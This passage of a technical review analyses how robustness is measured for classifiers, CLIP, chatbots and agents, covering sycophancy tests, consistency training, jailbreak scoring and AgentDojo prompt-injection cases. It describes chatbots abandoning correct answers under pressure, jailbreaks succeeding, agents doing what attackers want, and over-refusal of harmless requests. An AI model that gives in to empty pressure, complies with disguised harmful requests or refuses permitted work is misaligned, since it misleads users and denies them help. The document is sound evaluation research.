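Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, had people filter the altered texts instead. They built the AdvGLUE benchmark by applying 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Five people labelled each machine-altered text that passed some automatic checks, and the text was kept only if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original one. On SST-2, another set of film reviews, this process cut TextFooler's success rate from 95.38% to 8.97%.

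According to the paper's summary, such losses occur because around 90% of the altered texts either changed the meaning or misled people too, but the detailed figures in its appendix support a different explanation.

| What happened to TextFooler's successes on SST-2 | Share |
|---|---|
| Removed because they did not fool the other models | 63.6% |
| Removed because too many words had changed | 11.1% |
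| Removed because fewer than four people agreed | 10.6% |
| Removed because people agreed on a different label | 5.4% |
| Kept | 9.4% |

People saw only about a quarter of the successful attacks, and 37% of those passed. If the same share of the others had passed, human filtering alone would have reduced the success rate to about 35% rather than 9%. The 35% may itself be too low, because the four-vote rule would also reject some unaltered reviews. Individual annotators labelled 89.2% of unaltered reviews correctly, so if their mistakes were independent, about 9% of these reviews would get fewer than four correct votes.

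The 5.4% of texts with a new label are the clearest errors in the original success rate. SST-2 has only two labels, so when a model stopped predicting the old label on these texts, it predicted the new one and agreed with people. The original success rate includes these predictions as successful attacks.

For the texts that remain, truth proximity holds as far as the annotators could tell. The best model that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 60.86% on AdvGLUE, compared with 92.67% on GLUE. But the AdvGLUE score is not a robust accuracy, because most of the benchmark's texts were selected because they had fooled other models.

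Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured whether people still give altered texts the original label. They used nine word-substitution attacks to alter reviews and recruited 378 people to judge over 3,000 original and altered texts. People gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on altered texts.

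For two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, people chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. For TextFooler, they chose it 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for unaltered text.

This seems to contradict Morris and colleagues. If 85.9% of TextFooler's successes on MR kept their label, counting only those would lower its success rate from 86.6% to about 74%, far above the 10.6% that Morris and colleagues found. The calculation is rough because the two studies attacked different models. But most of the gap probably arises because Morris and colleagues required texts to keep their meaning and grammar, while Dyrmishi and colleagues counted texts that kept their label. Truth proximity depends on the label, but meaning and style matter more to an attacker who has to avoid suspicion. People suspected that a computer had altered 61.5%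 of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

### Tests that need a label and tests that don't

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method that combines metamorphic testing of language models with small labelled tests.

| Test | Example | To pass, the model must | Needs a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Answer "positive" or "neutral" | Yes |
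| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Keep its answer | No |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline | Not become more positive | No |

The same system can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so a team that runs only the first kind may wrongly conclude that the system is reliable. In late 2019, Microsoft's commercial sentiment service failed an invariance test on only 5.6% of tweets when a typo swapped two neighbouring letters, but it failed on every sentence built like the first example in the table.

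A model that always gives the same answer passes both label-free tests in the table, but other directional tests specify what the new answer should be. To test models that judge whether two questions are duplicates, Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in only one question of each pair, so the pair could no longer be duplicates. BERT still classified 35.1% of these pairs as duplicates, and RoBERTa, a related model, 30.1%.

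*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts these changes to large language models. It says CheckList checks the relation between two outputs rather than whether an output is correct, but this is true only of CheckList's invariance and directional tests.

Contrast sets go further by giving every altered text its own label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of inputs close to an original, each with its correct label. Experts write the new versions, often deliberately changing the correct label. A model is "contrast consistent" on a set if it labels every version correctly, so h(x') = c(x') for every x' in the set. This is the error-region definition applied to a few chosen inputs instead of the whole ball. Any failure is therefore a mistake near the original, but a model can pass and still make mistakes on nearby inputs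 outside the set.

Counterfactually edited data applies the same idea to training as well as testing. An editor changes a text just enough to give it a different label. The "cool" and "cold" reviews form such a pair. A model that answers "positive" to both has a flip rate of zero on the pair, but its accuracy is 50% and it is not contrast consistent, because its answer should have changed with the label.

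### Rewording questions for large language models

Researchers now often reword whole questions instead of replacing single words. The new wording, unlike a user's objection, gives a language model no reason to change its answer.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and consistency separately in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five new versions of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and tested 34 models. On average, the models gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated among models with more than 15 billion parameters (0.79) but negatively correlated among smaller models (−0.51).

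Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the weakest models may repeat an answer because they understand little of the question, but say this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are wrong most often. A likely explanation is that some models always chose the same option number. Four of the weakest have the same scores as each other on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as one would expect if they did this. The order of the options never changed, so such a model would be perfectly consistent and right about a quarter of the time.

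A consistency score can have this weakness even if it uses labels. *RoParQ* (2025) reports accuracy alongside a score based on how much a model's accuracy varies across three versions of each question. A model that gets all three versions wrong shows no variation, so it looks perfectly consistent even if its three wrong answers differ.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Rewording the questions usually changed overall accuracy by less than five points, but it changed many individual results. Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, answered 58.9% of one set of maths problems correctly in their original wording, and 54.3% when the researchers took its most common result across all versions of each problem. The result changed for 23.3% of the problems. If each result was simply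 right or wrong, about 14% of the problems went from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, so the changes largely cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

The same measure is harder to interpret on the factual questions. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on one set with both methods, although 23.1% of its results changed. Faghih and colleagues graded these answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of the changes may have been between a wrong answer and no answer. All of the changes must have been of this kind for Qwen-3 0.6B on the other factual set, where 9.1% of its results changed even though it got nothing right with either method. The measure also doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another, so it differs from the flip rate.

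Stronger models were more consistent, but their ordinary accuracy still didn't reflect some of their failures. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording. But its results differed between versions for 15.05% of the problems, so it got at least one version of each of those wrong, and its robust accuracy over these rewordings is at most about 85%. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

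Some of the variation could also come from faulty rewordings. People checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and judged that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning. Because each problem has several versions, a few faulty ones could explain part of GPT-4.1's 15%. Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions did not change under a stricter check with several judges.

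*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write harmful rewordings. Larger models made fewer errors on any single rewording, but still failed on the worst ones. The paper calculates robustness only over questions that a model first answered correctly. If this rule were applied to Qwen-3 0.6B's maths results, about 24% of its correct answers would count as overturned by rewording, and the problems it solved only after rewording would be left out.

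## Training towards the model's own answer or towards the label

Developers who want a model to withstand small changes usually train it on altered inputs, and each altered input needs a target answer. The target can be the correct label of the original input, which matches the corrupted-instance definition, or the model's own answer to the original, which matches the original-prediction definition and requires no label. The attack that produces the altered inputs also needs a reference answer, because it searches for a change that moves the model away from that answer.

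### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found a problem with using the true label in that search. They trained an ImageNet classifier on images, half of which they had replaced with attacked versions. The attack took a single step, moving every colour value by the same amount in whichever direction most increased the network's loss on the true label. When they tested the network with the same attack, this time changing each colour value by 8 brightness levels, it correctly labelled 88.7% of the attacked images but only 76.6% of the unchanged ones.

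Robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, so the 88.7% can't be the network's robust accuracy. The attack must have corrected the network's answer on at least 12% of the images. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. A one-step attack changes an image in a simple way that depends on the true label, and they believe the network had learned to recognise the label from the change. They then trained and tested a network with an attack that doesn't need the true label, because it aims at the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. The effect disappeared, with accuracy at 73.4% on attacked images and 77.3% on unchanged ones.

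For testing, they recommended replacing the true label with the network's own most likely label. The same replacement worked badly in training. Networks trained this way scored 40.9% under attack at 8 levels, compared with 37.9% for a network with no robust training and 76.2% for one trained on attacks that aimed at the least likely class. The training target was the true label in every version, and only the method of finding the change to the input differed.

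*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even from attacks that didn't use the true label, and argues that it results naturally from training on one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared with attacks that take many small steps, which later methods such as that of Mądry and colleagues use. They also found that one-step training gives little protection against many-step attacks. A network that had learned to resist the one-step attack that targets the least likely class classified only 3.0% of images correctly when the attack took many steps.

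### Training on unlabelled images

Virtual adversarial training removes the label from both the search and the target. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced it mainly to improve ordinary accuracy when few training examples have labels. For each input x, the method looks for the small change r that makes

D( p(x, θ̂), p(x + r, θ) )

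as large as possible, and then adjusts the model to reduce this value. Here p is the model's list of class probabilities, D measures how far apart two such lists are, θ stands for the model's parameters, and θ̂ is a frozen copy of their current values. Because of the frozen copy, training moves only the answer on the changed input, whereas TRADES pulls both answers towards each other. The full loss adds the average of this term over all inputs to the ordinary loss on the labelled ones.

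In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, a longer paper on the method, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) call the model's answers "virtual" labels. They justify using these labels by arguing that a model trained on enough labelled examples should already be close to the truth, which is an approximate form of initial correctness.

Two groups then used unlabelled images to make classifiers robust. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, compared training towards the model's current answer, as in virtual adversarial training, with training towards a fixed label from a separate classifier that they had first trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, training on 4,000 labelled images alone gave a robust accuracy of 32.5% against changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images and using both kinds of target raised it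 to 54.1%, which was 1.4 points below the result with true labels for every image.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) used fixed targets and measured how much true labels would have helped. They trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with a large set of extra images, and tested against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels.

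| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 with true labels | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 labelled by a classifier | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the images rather than their labels. This makes sense because a classifier that is right about 95% of the time mostly supplies the true labels as targets.

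Both groups got better results on CIFAR-10 from fixed targets than from the model's changing answers. Uesato and colleagues collected their extra images from the web. When they increased the number from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, which they attribute to images that didn't belong to any of the ten classes.

### Making CLIP robust

In these experiments the model had one fixed task. The choice of target matters more for CLIP, because people use it for many tasks that its developers never trained it on. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and gives similar embeddings to a picture and its description. To classify a picture, it picks the text, such as "A photo of a cat", whose embedding is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification when CLIP wasn't trained on those classes. Systems that answer questions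 about pictures, such as LLaVA, also use CLIP's image encoder, the part that produces image embeddings.

The first method for making this encoder robust was TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which uses labels. Let z be an altered version of an image x whose correct class is y, and let s_k be the similarity between the embedding of z and the text for class k. TeCoA searches within the budget for the z that maximises

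−log( exp(s_y) / sum of exp(s_k) over all classes k )

and trains the encoder to reduce that value. This pulls the altered image towards the text for its correct class and away from the texts for the other classes.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, replaced the label with the original encoder's output. Their method, FARE, searches for the z that maximises

‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

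where φ is the encoder in training and φ_orig is CLIP's encoder as it was before. The formula contains no classes or texts. Because x lies in its own ball, a loss of zero would mean that the new encoder gives every training image its old embedding, and that no permitted change can move it.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with both methods on ImageNet, using budgets of 2 and 4 levels, and tested them on ImageNet and 13 other image collections. The robust accuracies below are for attacks of 2 levels and are measured against the original labels for both methods, although FARE trains without labels.

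| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other collections, clean | Other collections, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2 levels) | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% |
| FARE (2 levels) | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| TeCoA (4 levels) | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% |
| FARE (4 levels) | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% |

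TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues explain that TeCoA arranges image embeddings around the texts for ImageNet's classes, which can distort how those embeddings relate to any other text.

FARE's advantage is smaller under attack and comes from its higher clean accuracy. For the encoders trained at 4 levels, dividing average accuracy under attack by average clean accuracy shows that the attack overturned about 25% of FARE's correct answers on the other collections and 22% of TeCoA's. FARE's correct answers were therefore less stable than TeCoA's, even though FARE trains for stability.

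With attacks of 4 levels, the same FARE and TeCoA encoders average 32.4% and 31.9%, and almost all of the difference comes from PCAM, a collection of medical tissue images in two classes. FARE scores 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% under attack, as one would expect from a model that gives nearly every image the same label. Without PCAM, the averages fall to 31.0% and 30.9%.

FARE doesn't always preserve CLIP's accuracy, either. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with the encoder trained at 4 levels, slightly below TeCoA's 22.5%. The loss keeps embeddings in place only for the training images, and ImageNet probably contains few images that resemble satellite images.

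The results for LLaVA favour FARE more clearly. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped in each robust encoder without retraining the rest of LLaVA. The average score on four captioning and question-answering tests fell from 76.2 to 65.0 with FARE and to 55.2 with TeCoA, again for the versions trained at 4 levels. TeCoA's loss depends only on an embedding's direction, so training can change the embedding's length, which LLaVA also uses. With the original encoder, an attack that made LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell stocks, worked on every image. Both robust encoders stopped it.

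Later methods use text as a guide again. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits FARE with reducing TeCoA's overfitting to its training classes, but proposes improving the text guidance instead of removing it. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods after training on captioned web images. FARE again had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on nearly every measure, and the paper's own text-guided method usually did better than both.

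### Consistency training for language models

Consistency training applies the same idea to a language model's prompts. Developers take a plain prompt and a manipulated version of it, and train the model to respond to the second as it responded to the first. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They recorded the model's reasoning and answer to each plain question, added a remark in which the user suggests an answer, and trained the model to give the recorded response anyway, without checking whether it was right.

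On new tasks, the suggestion made the original model 23 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. After training, the increase was 3 points, compared with 16 points for a control model trained on its own responses to plain prompts only. The training also reduced the effect of eight other kinds of misleading cue by an average of 37%, although none of them had appeared in it.

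At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this method on larger models and added a second version that works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The new version minimises the average, over layers and positions in the text, of

‖h(manipulated prompt) − h_orig(plain prompt)‖²

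where h is the activation in the model being trained and h_orig the activation in the original model. The formula has the same form as FARE's, except that it uses manipulations prepared in advance instead of searching for the worst one. Irpan and colleagues apply it only to the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

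A test of the idea, run before any training, copied activations from the plain prompt into a small model while it read the manipulated one. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

They compared both versions with ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers from older models and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model towards its response to the plain prompt and away from its response to the manipulated one. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two columns of results come from training against sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong suggestion. The last two come from separate training against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it, and each figure averages two tests.

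| Training | Resists wrong suggestion | Accuracy on plain questions | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Older models' answers | 81.4% | 66.4% | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Own responses | 89.2% | 89.1% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Own activations | 86.7% | 87.8% | 38.1% | 88.3% |

Training on the model's own responses nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The increase was measured on harmless requests that look harmful, so it would be smaller for ordinary users. Matching activations caused fewer of these refusals but prevented fewer jailbreaks. Against sycophancy, the two methods did about equally well across the five models in the study. The gains were larger for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, which resisted 67.8% of wrong suggestions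 before training and about 80% after training with either method.

The comparison with fixed answers depends heavily on which model produced them. For sycophancy, they came from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, and accuracy on plain questions fell by 24 points. For jailbreaks, they came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation, and the model trained on them answered more harmless requests than the one trained on its own responses. Neither set was verified as correct, so the experiment compares fresh answers with old ones and doesn't show how either would compare with true labels.

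Training towards a whole response can also make a model less likely to mention what influenced its answer. The model produced the target response without seeing the user's suggestion, so the response never mentions one. In Chua and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 acknowledged the suggestion in 4% of the answers that agreed with it, and in none after training. Experiments on two small open models in 2026 found a much larger drop. A method that rewards the model only for how often it gives the suggested answer, without constraining the wording, largely avoided the drop.

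### Whether the original mistakes survive

One objection to using a model's own answers as targets is that some of them are wrong. FARE preserves these mistakes by design. If its loss reached zero, every training image that CLIP had misclassified would stay misclassified under any allowed perturbation. The ImageNet results are consistent with this. At the smaller budget, TeCoA raised clean accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2%, while FARE left it nearly unchanged at 74.2%.

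To test how much wrong targets matter, Uesato and colleagues trained classifiers with error rates from 7% to 48% and used each one's answers for 16,000 CIFAR-10 images as targets for training a new model. With ordinary training, the new model reproduced most of the mistakes, and its accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional point of error in the targets. With robust training, robust accuracy hardly changed until the error rate passed 23%. Even at 48%, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than the best result without unlabelled images.

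Their explanation is that these images mainly teach the model to keep its answer steady, and an image with the wrong target can still teach that. The result is good evidence that imperfect targets are better than none, but weaker evidence that the wrong targets do no harm. Robust accuracy was only about 50%, so many of the images with wrong targets may have been difficult ones that the model would have got wrong anyway. The training data also included 4,000 true labels, which FARE and consistency training do not use.

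Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could make a language model "consistently *unsafe*". In their jailbreak experiments, they avoided this by keeping only the harmful requests that the model had refused when they were stated plainly. This filter serves the same purpose as a label, because someone has to decide that refusal is the right answer. Without it, a model that explained how to make a weapon when asked directly would learn to do so however the request was disguised. Africa and Mani reported in 2026 that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

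Chua and colleagues did not filter factual questions this way. They also chose the user's suggestion at random, so it was sometimes correct. When the model had got the plain question wrong and the user suggested the right answer, the training taught the model to ignore the user and repeat its mistake. Neither their tests nor those of Irpan and colleagues would detect this, because in both the user always suggests a wrong answer. Accuracy on plain questions doesn't reveal it either. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose slightly, from 81.4% to 82.3%, after training on its own responses, so the training did no general harm, but the model still got almost 18% of the questions wrong.

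True labels also have a weakness as training targets, because an altered image keeps the original's label even if its true label has changed. Training towards the model's original answer wouldn't help, because that answer is the same label whenever the model got the original image right. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes estimating the correct label probabilities for the altered image from the predictions of a robustly trained classifier.

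## Chatbots that change their answer under pressure

Training a chatbot to keep its answer when a user objects helps only if the answer was right. Most sycophancy tests can check whether it was, because they use questions with known answers. The tester asks a question, disputes the chatbot's answer and records the reply. The original-prediction definition counts every changed answer as a failure. Judged against the correct answer, a change from right to wrong is a failure, but a change from wrong to right is a correction. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree here, because an objection doesn't alter the correct answer to a factual question.

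### Changes for the better and for the worse

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 mathematics and 500 medical questions. A scripted user disputed the answers at four levels, from a plain contradiction to an invented citation. Objections that named an answer gave the correct one if the chatbot had been wrong, and a wrong one if it had been right. A language model graded the answers, and 15,345 replies were usable.

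| Change after the objection | All three chatbots | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right ("progressive") | 43.52% | 53.22% |
| Right to wrong ("regressive") | 14.66% | 9.25% |
| Either | 58.19% | 62.47% |

Of the three chatbots, Gemini changed its answers most often overall but had the lowest rate of right-to-wrong changes. It is therefore the most or least sycophantic of the three depending on whether the definition counts all changes or only those from right to wrong.

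The total is not quite a flip rate, because it leaves out switches from one wrong answer to another. The percentages are also shares of all replies, including those where that change was impossible. Gemini's right-to-wrong rate may be low partly because fewer of its first answers were right. At least 53% of its replies followed a wrong first answer, so at most 47% followed a right one, and the objections overturned at least about 20% of those right answers. The same calculation for all three chatbots together gives at least about 26%.

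Overall, the objections raised the share of correct answers by about 29 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the chatbots recognised their mistakes, because many of the objections told them the correct answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, corrected itself more than 95% of the time when the user named the right answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), by contrast, used objections that were the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. The two models abandoned right answers for wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but corrected wrong answers only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

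Naming an answer also distorted one of SycEval's comparisons. Fanous and colleagues reported more sycophancy when the user objected before the chatbot answered (61.75%) than afterwards (56.52%). But an objection that comes first has to name an answer, and the two weakest of the later objections did not name one. When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to those two, the result reversed in three of five experiments on small open models. They scored replies against another reference, the user's answer, and counted every reply that matched it, right or wrong.

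Three imaginary chatbots illustrate which behavior each score rewards. Each chatbot first answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The user then argues for a wrong answer to each of those 70 questions and for the correct answer to each of the other 30.

| Chatbot | Changed answers | Right to wrong | Correct after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives in | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Never changes | 0 | 0 | 70 |
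| Checks, and changes only if it was wrong | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The stubborn chatbot has a better flip rate than the one that checks, and their right-to-wrong rates are equal. The one that checks does better only on accuracy after the objection. Strict robust accuracy would be 70% for both, because it also requires a correct answer before the objection.

Later studies treat wrong-to-right changes differently. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses SycEval's method but counts only right-to-wrong changes, arguing that the others are not clearly errors. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval's overall rate because it rises whether a model accepts a valid correction or gives in to empty pressure. *PARROT* (2025) sorts replies into eight outcomes, including "self-correction" and "stubborn error". A stubborn error resembles a stably wrong input, and neither the flip rate nor the right-to-wrong rate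 includes it.

### Objections with and without evidence

An objection can contain real evidence, and then a chatbot that ignores it is making a mistake of its own. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the two situations separately:

- Unsupported yielding is the share of initially right answers that become wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?"
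- Rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that become right when the model receives a note with relevant evidence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article.

They tested four small open models on four sets of questions. The last column is for the same notes presented as the user's own opinion.

| Model | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's claim |
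|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-8B yielded to pressure far less than the other models but updated almost as often on reference notes, so resisting pressure doesn't require ignoring evidence. But training a model to resist pressure can make it ignore evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, unsupported yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, but updating on reference notes fell by 53.7. A test that counted only changed answers would count both drops as improvements. Training on both behaviours together cut yielding by 26.4 points and left updating almost unchanged, although the conflict remained for some other models and question sets.

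Because the notes always supported the correct answer, a model that accepted everything it read would score 100% on rational updating. It would also score 100% on unsupported yielding, so a tester needs both rates. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, likewise found that a model that readily updates does not necessarily update selectively.

Some answers also change without any objection, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore replayed each conversation with and without the objection, and subtracted the rate of change without it from the rate with it. They ran about 760,000 replays with eleven models. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when nobody had objected. Using an ordinary flip rate to measure sycophancy would include all of these changes.

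On the arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 changed their answers for different reasons. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Sonnet gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, while Haiku gave up right answers more often, by 16.5 points. Sonnet usually responded to an objection by working through the problem again, and when it did, at least 84% of its replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku showed no calculation for most of its changes.

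Huang and Zhang also used 240 short moral stories and treated no verdict as the truth. Without a true label, only the original-prediction definition applies, and it gave no stable ranking of the models. Stating a contrary opinion increased GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict by 38.1 points and Haiku's by 13.1. Mildly questioning the verdict without offering another increased GPT-5 mini's rate by only 4.7 points but Haiku's by 21.7. A single sycophancy score for either model would therefore depend on which kind of objection the tester chose.

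### Three references for a refusal

The same problem can arise when a chatbot refuses a plainly stated harmful request but answers a disguised version. A tester can compare the answer with the chatbot's response to the plain request, with the developer's policy, or with what would actually help someone do harm. The first comparison uses the original-prediction definition, while the other two use competing versions of the true label.

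Suppose a tester disguises 100 requests from a list of supposedly harmful ones, but 15 of the 100 are harmless. The last three columns show whether the attack succeeds under each reference.

| Requests | Response to the plain request | Response to the disguised request | Changed | Breaks policy | Helps do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 harmful | Refusal | Refusal | No | No | No |
| 20 harmful | Refusal | Useful help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
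| 25 harmful | Refusal | Forbidden but useless answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 harmful | Useful help | Useful help | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 harmless | Answer | Answer | No | No | No |
| 5 harmless | Refusal | Refusal | No | No | No |
| Success rate | | | 45% | 50% | 25% |

The same outputs give success rates of 45%, 50% and 25%. A simpler test that counts every response except a refusal as a success would give 60%, because it includes the ten ordinary answers to harmless requests. The five harmful requests that the chatbot answers even without a disguise are like stably wrong inputs, and a comparison with its response to the plain request misses them.

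None of these rates shows that the chatbot refuses a third of the harmless requests. A chatbot that refused everything would score 0% on all of them. If a chatbot answered a harmless request stated plainly but refused the disguised version, the refusal would count as a change under the first comparison but not as harm under the other two. To measure over-refusal, a tester has to include requests labeled as ones the chatbot should answer.

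Real test sets do contain harmless requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published list of 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' policies. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any disguise. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, might break it for seven, and clearly would not for two. A model that refuses such requests looks safer on this list, although some of its refusals are over-refusals.

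Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared several ways of scoring the same outputs. They collected 1,361 responses from four models and had five people rate how fully each one complied with the forbidden request. They converted the median rating to a scale from 0 to 1. Their own evaluator asks a language model whether the response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was, and then calculates

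score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content.

| Evaluator | What it looks for | Average score minus human score |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | No typical words of refusal | +0.48 |
| PAIR | A breach of ethical, legal or safety guidelines | +0.15 |
| StrongREJECT | Specific and convincing help | +0.01 |

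String matching tended to reverse the human ranking of the attacks, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Souly and colleagues explain that the attacks most likely to prevent a refusal also tended to make the model less capable, so its answers were of little use. They intended both the human ratings and StrongREJECT to measure usefulness to an attacker, so the close agreement between the two is partly to be expected. Someone checking whether a chatbot broke its developer's policy might reasonably prefer a different evaluator.

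*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes a similar point when it warns that two evaluators can disagree without either being wrong. But evaluators also make plain mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that six evaluators differed substantially in how well they agreed with human labels, and notes that false alarms inflate the success rate. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues calculate the reported rate, on average, as

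(share of real successes detected) × α + (share of failures miscounted as successes) × (1 − α).

In their example, two chatbots both have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator judges 80% of each one's responses correctly. For the first chatbot, the evaluator detects 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, which gives a reported rate of 60%. For the second, it detects 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, which gives 46%. The second chatbot looks safer only because the evaluator makes different mistakes on its responses.

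The definitions for classifiers count an input as a failure if any permitted change works. A chatbot can give different responses to the same prompt, so a tester also has to decide how many responses to allow. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that gave one attack method 392 responses per request and another method only one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but this difference doesn't show that the first method is better.

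### Agents with a task to finish

For AI agents, the user's task provides a more definite reference. *AgentDojo* (2024) tests agents on 97 tasks and on 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user's task with something an attacker wants the agent to do. It reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.
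- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

An agent that never does anything has a targeted attack success rate of zero, but its utility is also zero. Reporting both scores reveals this problem, just as reporting clean accuracy does for an image classifier that gives every picture the same label.

*AgentDojo* sometimes also reports one minus utility under attack and calls it the untargeted attack success rate. Like corrupted-instance risk, this includes failures that would have happened anyway. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks without an attack and 50% under attack, its untargeted attack success rate is 50%, although the attack lowered its completion rate by only 10 percentage points.

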